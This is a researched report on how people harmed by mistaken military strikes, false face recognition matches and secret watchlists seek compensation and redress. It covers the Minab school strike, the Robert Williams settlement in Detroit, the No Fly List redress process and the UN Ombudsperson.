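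Congress has repeatedly asked for information about the strike. In July Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter in which senators demanded the complete investigation and an unclassified version by 20 July. Senator Kaine's office (2026) released another asking why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned about it. Amnesty International USA noted that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon releases the findings. The limit is in the committee's version of the annual defence bill and will not take effect unless Congress passes it.

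In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to a summary in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 20 October Hegseth said that the inquiry was still open and that the Pentagon would publish the results when the time came, according to *Хегсет* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. No release, payment or formal claim has been reported since the elections.

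The United States has not clearly admitted responsibility either. Donald Trump blamed Iran in March. In June he said that "nobody did that on purpose", and later that month, "I don't think it was us." The Pentagon has gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. That is little help to a family, because the condolence system that failed the al-Rawis begins with a finding that American forces killed a civilian, and the military has published no such finding for Minab.

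The most detailed official findings so far come from the United Nations. In September its fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that American forces meant to hit the building, but not that they meant to hit a school. It found that they were reckless because they attacked without the checks that would have told them what the building was, a failure that went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The mission also examined a strike in Lamerd the same day and put the combined death toll at 178 or more, according to the Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Subtracting the 22 people killed in Lamerd from 178 leaves 156 for Minab, which is the prosecutor's count.

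If the mission is right, the United States owes reparation. But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot order anyone to pay. The State Department said it did not find the report credible.

### Why American courts are closed

A family from Minab who found an American lawyer would meet a series of obstacles, each of which could end the case.

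**The government's immunity.** Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has waived that immunity. The main waiver for injuries is the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over wrongful acts by federal employees much as they could sue a private employer. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets American courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law, such as war crimes, but it does not waive the government's immunity.

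**Injuries abroad.** The 1946 act excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this exception covers every injury suffered in a foreign country, wherever the careless act took place. Before then, lawyers got around the exception by arguing that the real wrong had happened at a desk in the United States. That argument would otherwise fit Minab well, since Central Command has its headquarters in Florida and the Defense Intelligence Agency is in Washington.

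Another exception covers claims that arise from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". Families of passengers on Iran Air flight 655, an airliner that an American warship shot down over the Gulf in 1988, sued and pointed out that Congress had never declared war on Iran. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California held that "time of war" means actual hostilities, declared or not, and that the exception applies even when the crew killed civilians by mistake. The court also rejected the claims against the companies that had built the ship's air-defence system. A strike on the opening day of a bombing campaign fits this exception easily.

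**Individual officials.** A family might sue the commander or the analyst instead. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the government can certify that an employee was acting within the scope of the job, and the United States then replaces the employee as defendant. The case then fails on the same exceptions as a suit against the government. The act does not bar claims that an official violated the Constitution, but the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow them. In 2020 it rejected one by the parents of a Mexican teenager whom a US border agent had shot across the border.

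**Political questions.** Even if the government has waived its immunity, a court may decline to decide a case under the political question doctrine, which leaves to the president and Congress matters that the Constitution assigns to them or that courts have no workable standard for judging. Two cases from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. show how broadly courts have applied the doctrine.

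In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, saying it had links to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. The owner said the factory made medicine. The company asked the courts to declare that the refusal to compensate it broke international law, and to make officials withdraw what they had said about the owner. In 2010 the full appeals court dismissed the case because ruling on it would have required judges to decide whether the attack was justified, which the court held they could not do. It accepted that courts can decide whether a government action exceeds the powers that a statute or the Constitution grants.

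The second case, *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), looked better for the claimants but was also dismissed. In August 2012 an American drone strike in a Yemeni village killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a police officer. The family sought only a declaration that the killings were unlawful, not money, and said they were not challenging the drone programme as a whole. The court applied *El-Shifa* and ruled against them because the judges would have had to second-guess a decision to strike. In a separate opinion, Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who also wrote the ruling, called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check this power if judges did not.

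A lawyer for a Minab family could try to distinguish these cases by challenging only the failure to update a record, not the decision to bomb the naval base. That sounds like ordinary negligence, which courts know how to judge. The judges in *Koohi* did think they could examine the shooting down of an airliner, though they dismissed the case on other grounds. But a Washington court would probably see the state of the target file as part of the decision to strike, and the combat and foreign-country exceptions would still apply even if it did not.

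### A statute for deaths at sea

Since September 2025, American forces have been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the administration says carry drugs. The Intercept put the number killed at more than 220 by August 2026. A strike on 14 October 2025 killed six people, including Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two men from Trinidad whose families say they were travelling home from Venezuela. In January 2026, Joseph's mother and Samaroo's sister sued the United States in federal court in Massachusetts.

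Their case rests on laws that Congress wrote with ordinary shipping accidents in mind. The Death on the High Seas Act of 1920 allows a claim when a "wrongful act, neglect, or default" kills someone more than three nautical miles from the American shore. In the Suits in Admiralty Act, from the same year, the United States consents to be sued where a private person would face a maritime claim. The text of that act contains neither the foreign-country exception nor the combat exception, so the place of death removes two of the obstacles that stop the Minab families.

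Some obstacles remain. Courts have read another exception from the 1946 act, for officials' policy choices, into admiralty law, and the government can ask them to do the same with the act's combat exception. It can also raise the political question doctrine. The families respond that there is no war with drug smugglers, so firing a missile at a boat is an ordinary killing of the kind courts regularly judge. The president describes the campaign as an armed conflict, and a judge may have to decide who is right before reaching anything else.

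The act also limits compensation for a spouse, parent, child or dependent relative to financial loss, such as the wages the dead person would have sent home, and excludes grief. A parent who sued over the death of a seven-year-old under such a rule would recover little.

The Minab families could try to sue under maritime law. The school is on land, but a 1948 law extends maritime claims to injuries ashore caused by a vessel on navigable water, and American forces usually fire Tomahawks, the type of missile that hit the school, from ships and submarines. A court would have to stretch the law a long way to accept this argument for a wartime strike. The claim would also fall under the Public Vessels Act of 1925, which covers damage by government ships and lets foreigners sue only if their own country allows Americans to sue its government in similar circumstances. The families would therefore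 need to persuade an American judge that Iranian courts would hear an American's claim over an Iranian naval attack. They would have until the end of February 2028, two years after the strike, to sue.

### What Iran could claim

Under international law, the usual claimant for reparation after a breach of the laws of war is another state. A government that takes up an injury to its citizens is exercising diplomatic protection. The claim then belongs to the government, which can press it, settle it or drop it. Iran once made such a claim over a mass killing by American forces and obtained money.

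On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus, which was climbing out of Bandar Abbas on its way to Dubai, for an attacking fighter. The ship carried Aegis, an automated combat system that tracks aircraft for the crew. Its data correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. The error at Minab was nearly the reverse, because people there seem to have trusted a record that was wrong.

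President Ronald Reagan offered voluntary payments within days. Iran wanted a finding that the United States had broken the law, and in May 1989 it took the case to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. It relied on civil aviation treaties and on the two countries' 1955 treaty of friendship. The governments settled in February 1996, and Iran withdrew the case before the court had ruled on it.

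The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who had died. The rate was $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. Together these figures show how many there were of each. Paying $150,000 for all 248 would cost $37.2 million. The remaining $24.6 million is the extra $150,000 for each wage earner, so there were 164 wage earners and 84 others:

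164 × $300,000 + 84 × $150,000 = $49.2 million + $12.6 million = $61.8 million

The average payment was about $249,000, many times the Pentagon's usual condolence payment. The money came seven and a half years after the deaths and was for the families, not the Iranian treasury. The United States expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability, so the payment was legally amends, although it took a lawsuit between states to get it.

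At the same rates and on the prosecutor's figures, compensation for the Minab strike would total about $28 million, or roughly twice that in today's prices. This is low for the number of victims because a formula based on earnings awards the least for children. The 120 pupils would account for $18 million, and the 26 teachers, the driver and the technician for $8.4 million. The seven parents would add between $1.05 million and $2.1 million, depending on how many of them worked.

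The closest precedent for the mistake itself is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. Planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but their maps and databases showed the embassy in the wrong place. Three people died. Within three months the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and it later agreed to pay $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined several others. China secured these agreements without a court judgment because the United States wanted to repair the relationship.

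Iran has fewer legal options now than in 1989. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in 1986. The 1955 treaty provided consent for some disputes, but the United States announced its withdrawal from it in 2018, effective a year later. The aviation treaties do not cover an attack on a school. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague still exists, but it was set up for disputes that arose before 1981. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could make a special declaration accepting that court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but prosecutors could then also investigate crimes by Iranian officials, whom the same UN mission accused of crimes against humanity.

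The remaining route to a remedy is negotiation. Iran's team in the talks on pausing the war called itself "Minab 168", so the strike has some influence on the talks, but the families have little control over how their government uses it. Amnesty International found that the authorities had exploited their suffering for propaganda, and relatives told the Associated Press's sources that they feared retribution for speaking out. A peace agreement could also give up the families' claims. In 1981 the United States agreed that 52 Americans held in Tehran could not sue Iran, in exchange for their release. Congress did not create a fund for them until 2015.

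## Wrongful arrests after a face recognition match

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after face recognition software had picked out his photograph. Unlike the families of al-Qaim and Minab, he had a court that would hear his claim. Four years after the arrest, the city paid him $300,000 and accepted strict rules on how its officers use such software.

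### How a blurry still became an arrest warrant

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security cameras filmed him from above and did not capture his face clearly. Five months later a detective requested a face recognition search using a still from the footage. The fullest account of what followed is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the court filing that sets out Williams's allegations. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, represented him.

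Police start with a probe image, a picture of the person they want to identify. The software converts the face in it into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares that with the templates of stored photographs. It scores each one for similarity and returns a ranked list of candidates. A score of 93% means that the two templates are close by the software's own measure, not that there is a 93% chance the pictures show the same person. At most one person on the list can be the culprit, and if the culprit's photograph is not in the database, every candidate is wrong.

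Searching a larger database is more likely to return innocent people who look like the suspect. Florida's police system held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If software wrongly accepted one comparison in a million, a single search of that system would produce about 38 false candidates.

The Michigan State Police ran the Detroit search and sent back one name, Williams, matched to an expired driving licence. His current licence photo was also on file but had not come up as a likely match. The state police's report left out the score and the other candidates, and Detroit's detectives did not ask for them. The report included a warning in capitals that the result was not probable cause, the reasonable grounds for suspicion that police need for an arrest.

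Detective Donald Bussa, who took over the case, then put Williams's current licence photo in a line-up of six. A salesperson had spoken to the thief for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its staff appear in court. Bussa showed the photos to a security contractor instead. She had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same footage. She chose Williams while holding a still from it, after a detective had told her that the software had already found a match.

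Even a properly run line-up would have been weak evidence. Police normally choose the other photographs because they resemble the suspect. Here the software had chosen the suspect because he resembled the thief, so his photograph was likely to look the most like the thief. A witness who picks him repeats the software's mistake, but the identification looks to a magistrate like a second piece of evidence.

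Bussa's warrant request cited a face recognition "hit" and the contractor's identification, but did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness or that the probe image was poor. A magistrate approved it, and officers arrested Williams on his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody, sleeping on concrete. When officers showed him the still, he held it up to his face and asked if they couldn't see it was someone else. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

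### What the lawsuit produced

Williams sued the city, its police chief and Bussa in April 2021. He argued that they had violated the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. He also claimed racial discrimination under Michigan law, since he is Black and federal tests in 2019 had found that most face recognition software misidentifies some groups, including people of African descent, far more often than others.

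Williams's lawyers spent much of the next two years trying to get the police files. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, they asked the court in April 2022 to compel the city to answer their requests, and a magistrate judge agreed that June. A year later they asked for sanctions, partly because the city had sent a witness who was not prepared to testify. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* lists what they eventually obtained, including the state police's report, an internal memorandum about the false arrest and sworn testimony from officers.

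Williams and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city admitted no liability, and the version of the agreement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) omits the payment terms. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reported that the city council had approved $300,000 the month before. The sealed terms cover damages and legal fees together, so the public cannot tell how much Williams kept.

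The agreement also bound the police to new rules:

- A match and a line-up identification are no longer enough for an arrest. Officers need other independent, reliable evidence.
- Officers need a separate, reliable reason to put someone in a line-up. The witness must have seen the crime, and the officer running the line-up must not know who the suspect is.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match. Detectives must attach the report, including any flaws in the probe image, to a warrant request.

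Breaking the face recognition rules is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the city may not weaken these protections before then.

Williams had first wanted an apology and new rules, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The settlement gave him what the United Nations guide to remedy calls compensation and a guarantee of non-repetition, but no admission. When he filed the 2023 complaint, his photographs were still in the database that had produced the match.

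The rules appear to have led officers to use face recognition less often. Detroit police requested 115 searches in 2020, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. Only one of the nine produced a lead. These figures do not show how many wrongful arrests the rules have prevented, because the department does not count arrests that follow a search.

Detroit also had to audit every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a match. Where auditors found no independent evidence, the police had to notify the prosecutor. This part of the settlement could help people who were not part of the lawsuit, including people in prison, but only if the information reaches them or their lawyers. The ACLU (2024) noted that prosecutors "may" pass it on to defence lawyers. Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose important evidence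 that favours a defendant, though they are the first to judge what counts. In spring 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary of its findings.

### Why the city paid and the software companies did not

Williams could sue only because he knew about the match, which he discovered almost by accident. During his interrogation, an officer turned over a sheet of paper that showed the still beside his old licence photo, and he realised the police had used face recognition. The files he later obtained showed how the match had led to the warrant. The al-Rawi family had an admission that American forces killed their son, but no similar document showing whether AI had been involved.

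Williams also had a strong legal claim against a defendant over whom the court had jurisdiction. Section 1983 of the federal civil rights code lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while using power given by a state. Cities are liable under it only if their own policy or custom, including a failure to train, caused the violation. Detroit had no policy on face recognition when its detective requested the search in March 2019. Free counsel also mattered because the dispute over evidence lasted so long. ACLU lawyers and University of Michigan law students took the case, whereas the first lawyers Williams had approached about the criminal charge wanted large fees.

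For the match, the Michigan State Police used software from DataWorks Plus, which runs other companies' matching algorithms. DataWorks recommends algorithms from Rank One Computing or NEC. None of these companies was a defendant.

Section 1983 does not normally allow suits against a company that only sells software to police. In a 1989 case against the Michigan State Police, the Supreme Court held that state agencies cannot be sued for damages under it either. Williams might have brought a product claim under state law, but the software had found similar faces, as its makers designed it to do. DataWorks had told Detroit that some images might be "unsearchable" without correction, and a jury could easily have blamed the officers who ignored the warnings. Proving a defect would also have required the companies' technical records, while the case against Bussa rested mainly on what he had left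 out of a warrant request.

As a result, Detroit taxpayers paid for the mistake. The police department had spent $2.37 million on face recognition technology by 2022, nearly eight times what the city paid Williams. The settlement did not require any supplier to contribute or to change its product.

A private company can be sued when it takes part in the accusation. The ACLU of Maryland lists *Murphy v. EssilorLuxottica*, a Texas suit against an eyewear group that allegedly helped identify the wrong man as a robber. The company used the face recognition software but did not make it.

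### The other known cases

By July 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after relying on a false match. Most of the dates and detention times below come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon, and Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. The last column gives the latest step recorded in court papers or news reports. For the older suits, that is the filing, not the outcome.

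| Person and police force | Harm | Time held | Claim | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks; Woodbridge, New Jersey, 2019 | Arrested despite being miles from the crime | 10 days | Malicious prosecution | Sued in 2021 |
| Michael Oliver; Detroit, 2019 | Weeks of prosecution over a snatched phone | 2 to 3 days | Wrongful arrest | Sued in September 2020 |
| Robert Williams; Detroit, 2020 | Arrested in front of his children; later diagnosed with PTSD | 30 hours | Unlawful seizure; discrimination | Settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules |
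| Kimberlee Williams; three Maryland forces, 2021 | Lost her job; released far from home without money | 6 months | No suit recorded | ACLU wrote to the forces in April 2026 |
| Randal Quran Reid; Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, 2022 | Arrested in Georgia over a state he had never visited | 6 days | Malicious prosecution | Cases filed in Georgia in 2023 and Louisiana in 2024 |
| Porcha Woodruff; Detroit, 2023 | Arrested while eight months pregnant | About 11 hours | Wrongful arrest | ACLU filed a supporting brief in December 2024 |
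| Jason Killinger; Reno, Nevada, 2023 | Arrested after a private security system's match | Less than a day | Arrest without probable cause | Pending in October 2026 |
| Robert Dillon; Jacksonville Beach, Florida, 2024 | Accused of trying to lure a child; months of prosecution | Overnight | Unlawful arrest; seeks changes to police practice | Sued in June 2026; pending |
| Angela Lipps; Fargo, North Dakota, 2025 | Arrested at gunpoint in Tennessee while babysitting | 6 months | Seeks $10 million from the city and a detective | Sued in September 2026; pending |
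| Alain Vizcay Osorio; Florence, Kentucky | Jailed over a fraudulent cheque | Not stated | False arrest; malicious prosecution | Judge allowed the suit to proceed in November 2026 |

Osorio's case could help later claimants. Officials sued under Section 1983 usually plead qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and Osorio has yet to prove his claim. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and detectives can argue that it doesn't apply where a witness also picked the suspect's photo, as happened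 in more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases.

The officer who arrested Killinger testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that nothing corroborated the match, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. That admission may not be enough to make the city pay, because *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) explains that the police department's liability depends on how it trained its officers.

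Winning a court order does not always repair the harm. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes how Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested a man, called Nick in the article. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report remained when it should have been removed.

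### Face recognition in the hands of immigration agents

Detroit's rules forbid its officers to use face recognition on mobile devices or to assess immigration status, but they do not bind federal agents. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Mobile Fortify, a phone app with which agents photograph people in the street and search government databases for their faces. The government could keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Congressman Bennie Thompson said ICE officials had told lawmakers that the agency treated a match as definitive and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that, according to court testimony in Oregon, the app had returned two wrong names for the same woman.

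People wrongly detained by federal agents cannot sue under Section 1983, as Williams did, because it applies to officials using state power. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow a damages claim directly under the Constitution against a Border Patrol agent. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which did not help the Minab families, does allow claims for false arrest by federal law enforcement officers inside the United States.

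Someone wrongly arrested by federal agents after a face recognition match can seek damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but must first file a claim with the agency within two years. They can sue if the agency refuses the claim or takes longer than six months to decide. A judge decides the case without a jury, mostly under the law of the state where the arrest happened, and cannot award punitive damages. The act does not make the government pay a winner's legal fees, so small claims are hard to bring without a free lawyer. The government can also argue that relying on a face recognition app was a policy choice, which the act exempts. People whom agents scan and release within minutes have even less to claim, and may never learn whether the app returned the wrong name.

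### Matches that suspects never hear about

The 15 cases are a minimum. Neither the ACLU's April list nor the Dillon complaint includes Osorio, although, judging by his case number, he sued in early 2026. Several other cases took years to become public. For example, police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, and the press first reported the false match in January 2025.

A defendant who doesn't know about a match has no reason to challenge it. In Kimberlee Williams's case, someone on an email list for police and private investigators ran a bank's picture of a fraudster through face recognition and sent back her name. The bank's investigator told one Maryland force that software had identified her, but told the other two only that someone had "recognized" her, so their detectives may not have known that the identification came from software. Yu and Wessler say that the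 police concealed the match from the court that issued the warrant. The ACLU wrote to the forces more than four years after her release. Maryland allows three years for most civil claims, so it may have been too late for her to sue.

Courts have learned of some undisclosed matches only during a prosecution. According to the ACLU of Ohio, Cleveland police got a warrant to search a murder suspect's home without telling the judge that their lead came from face recognition. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and prosecutors appealed. In Florida, Willie Lynch argued that a false match had led to his arrest over a $50 drug sale in 2015, but he could not get enough information about the face recognition search to test this claim before trial. New Jersey now requires police to notify defendants when they have used the technology.

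Plea bargains probably hide more errors. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reported a warning from one of Williams's lawyers that a match can pressure an innocent person to plead guilty. The known victims are mainly people whose charges collapsed, often because they could prove they had been somewhere else.

Nobody knows how many cases are missing. In 2020, about 60% of Detroit's 115 searches, or roughly 69, produced a possible match. The EFF, a digital rights group, found that about 580 agencies and their sub-divisions had direct access to just one state's database, Michigan's. Most of their searches may have helped to find the right person or led nowhere, but no one can calculate an error rate without records linking each search to an arrest.

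When it is unclear whether police used face recognition, people can also bring mistaken claims. LaDonna Crutchfield sued Detroit over her arrest, saying officers told her that face recognition had matched her. The police say they did not use it in her case, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest*. A log of every search and the case it belonged to could settle that dispute, and Detroit's own audit relied on such a log.

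## Challenging a decision based on a secret file

Robert Williams's lawyers spent two years obtaining records from the Detroit police, and those records led to a settlement. If a border agency had stopped him because of an intelligence report, a judge might never have ordered the agency to disclose the report. Governments argue, often reasonably, that disclosure could expose an informant or show a suspect how to avoid surveillance. They commonly refuse even to say whether a file exists, a practice known as neither confirming nor denying.

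Some procedures try to address this problem by letting an official, judge or lawyer read the secret file in place of the person it concerns. How much this helps depends on what that reader has the power to order and how much the person learns about the accusation.

### How names reach the No Fly List

People on the American No Fly List cannot board any flight that lands in, leaves or crosses the United States. The list is part of the terrorist watchlist, a dataset of names, birth dates, fingerprints and photographs that the FBI's Threat Screening Center maintains. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that an intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates someone and the centre accepts or rejects the nomination. The usual test is reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. To be put on the No Fly List, a person must also pose a threat to an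 aircraft, the American homeland or a government facility abroad, or a threat of other violence that they are capable of carrying out. Some people are on the wider watchlist only because they are connected to a suspect.

People therefore choose the names on the lists, and software matches passengers against them. When a passenger books a flight, the airline sends the name, birth date and sex to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose Secure Flight program compares them with the lists. A mistake at either stage can harm a traveller.

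Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows how long a mistake in a nomination can stay hidden. In January 2005, police handcuffed and detained Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, when she tried to fly out of San Francisco. An FBI agent had misread the nomination form and ticked the wrong boxes. Ibrahim sued in 2006, and the government invoked state secrets to fight the case. No internal check caught the mistake, though it was plain on the form, and the agent learned of it only when Ibrahim's lawyers asked about the form in 2013. A federal judge ordered the government to correct its records the following year.

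The watchlist is also growing. The Washington Times (2025) reported that border agents' monthly matches against it rose from several dozen to more than 950 in September 2025, after the Trump administration classified Mexican cartels and several gangs as terrorist organisations. Many of the new names are probably common in Spanish, so more innocent people are likely to share a name with someone on the list.

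### What the redress procedure can correct

Congress requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give delayed or barred travellers a "timely and fair" process, as DHS acknowledges in its own filings. DHS does this through the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP). A traveller applies online, and DHS staff check whether the trouble came from the watchlist. If it did, they pass the case to the Threat Screening Center, which asks the agency that nominated the traveller to review the listing. DHS then writes to the traveller. The letter may report that officials have made any necessary changes, and it may include a seven-digit number to enter when booking, so that Secure Flight can distinguish the traveller from someone with the same name. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* found that DHS generally does not explain why it screened someone.

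Between December 2021 and September 2023, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent TRIP roughly 20,000 inquiries. Only 289 of them concerned the watchlist, according to GAO, whose figures are the latest available:

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to their watchlist status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it; officials had confused them with someone who was | 21 | 7% |
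| Moved to a less restrictive part of it | 9 | 3% |

Excluding the 21 namesakes, 268 of these people were on the watchlist, and 97 of them (36%) were removed or moved down. That is a high rate for a list of terrorism suspects, though not all 97 listings were necessarily mistakes. Some people may have belonged on the list when an agency nominated them and later cut their ties with a suspect.

TRIP is good at separating namesakes and can remove people whose listings are out of date. It can also correct a record that mixes an innocent traveller's details with a suspect's, as happened to Nadia in the invented case. GAO lists such mix-ups among the known causes of error. TRIP is much weaker when an agency has the right person but has drawn the wrong conclusion, because the traveller cannot rebut an accusation without knowing what it is.

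The procedure is also limited to travel. Police who stop a driver may see that the driver is on the watchlist, and the FBI instructs them not to mention it. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations, including several that agencies set deadlines for answering inquiries. By August the agencies had carried out one of the 24.

### What Latif and Fikre won

Until 2015, TRIP would not tell people whether they were on the No Fly List, even after an airline had turned them away. Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents, several of them military veterans, challenged this in *Latif v. Holder*. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon held that the procedure violated their right to due process because it gave them no notice of the reasons and no meaningful chance to respond. That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

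The government then added two stages, open only to citizens, nationals and permanent residents who have been refused boarding. At the second stage, applicants can have their status confirmed and receive the reasons "where possible", and they can reply with evidence. At the third, the head of the TSA decides whether they stay on the list. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the new process was fair enough, even though the government had withheld some of its reasons from people still on the list.

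Few people have used it. In the 22 months GAO studied, nine asked for more information. One of them moved to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open at the end. One person appealed to the head of the TSA and stayed on the list.

Suing can bring a faster review. When the screening centre learns that a TRIP applicant has gone to court, it gives the agencies ten days to send updates that might affect the person's status. But the government can take the claimant off the list and then ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that nothing remains to decide.

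The government tried this with Yonas Fikre, an American citizen who had once lived in Sudan. Fikre said the FBI had put him on the list because he refused to inform on members of his religious community, according to the law firm Dorsey (2024). He also alleged that police in the United Arab Emirates had jailed and tortured him at the FBI's request. The government removed him from the list in 2016, and a trial judge accepted that the case was over, but an appeals court disagreed, according to Justia's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024).

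In March 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let Fikre continue his lawsuit, even though the government had promised not to put him back on the No Fly List based on "currently available information". A defendant who stops the disputed conduct has a "formidable burden" to show that it will not start again (Howe 2024, *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*). The promise did not meet that burden because it left open whether Fikre could be relisted for doing the same things in future, such as attending the same mosque.

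Government lawyers had warned that such cases could force them to reveal classified information. The court let the suit proceed despite this warning, but Justice Neil Gorsuch called the judgment "provisional", The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reported. Two justices added that the ruling did not require officials to show Fikre secret material. He can keep asking in court why he was on the list, but the government can still refuse to answer.

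Damages are harder to get. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), the Supreme Court let Muslim men who said they had been put on the No Fly List for refusing to become informants seek damages from individual FBI agents under a religious freedom law. In 2024, an appeals court found the agents immune.

### The UN Ombudsperson

People on the United Nations list of those linked to Islamic State and al-Qaeda, by contrast, usually know they are on it, because the UN publishes the names with a short summary of the reasons. Member states must freeze their money and stop them travelling. A committee of the 15 Security Council members decides who goes on the list.

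At first, people who said the committee was wrong had no independent body to complain to. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measures against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had no chance to answer the evidence. The Security Council created the office of the Ombudsperson in 2009 and strengthened the office's powers in 2011.

A request passes through several steps:

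1. **Information gathering.** The Ombudsperson asks the state that proposed the name, and other states with a connection to the case, for facts and evidence. This took six months in each of the six most recent cases that UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) lists.
2. **Dialogue.** The Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, usually in an interview in the petitioner's own country. This lasts two months, or up to four with an extension.
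3. **Report.** The Ombudsperson sends the committee an analysis of the evidence and recommends keeping or removing the name, then answers the members' questions.
4. **Decision.** If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. If the recommendation is to remove it, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members vote to keep it or one of them has the matter sent to the Security Council.

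The last rule gives the office most of its power. On most UN sanctions committees, a single objecting state can keep a name on the list. Here, a state that wants to keep a name listed against the Ombudsperson's advice must persuade the other 14 members or take the matter to the Council. The United Nations said in the first half of 2024 that the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

By September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions, and 102 had completed the process. The committee granted 71 of those, or 70%. The success rate has fallen over time. In early 2016 UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2016) reported 59 completed cases with 11 refusals, so 48 petitioners, or 81%, had succeeded. Of the 43 cases decided since then, 23 succeeded, or 53%. The people with the best cases may have applied first.

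Yassine Chekkouri's petition, for example, took more than 14 months. The office sent it to the committee on 23 June 2023, reported ten months later and presented the report in June 2024. The committee removed him on 23 August, and he received formal notice on 6 September.

The office's weak point is obtaining evidence. The Ombudsperson has 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified material, including one with the United States from early 2016, and one ad hoc arrangement. Governments don't have to use them. In the two cases that finished between March and September 2024, seven states did not reply. The first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, raised the office's limited powers with the UN Secretary-General in 2015, according to the Charity & Security Network.

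A state that sends the Ombudsperson little evidence risks losing the case. The Ombudsperson recommends removal if there is no longer a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing, and expects governments to answer a petitioner's account with more than the published summary. Since June 2024, petitioners have received the Ombudsperson's report with sensitive passages blacked out, instead of only a summary.

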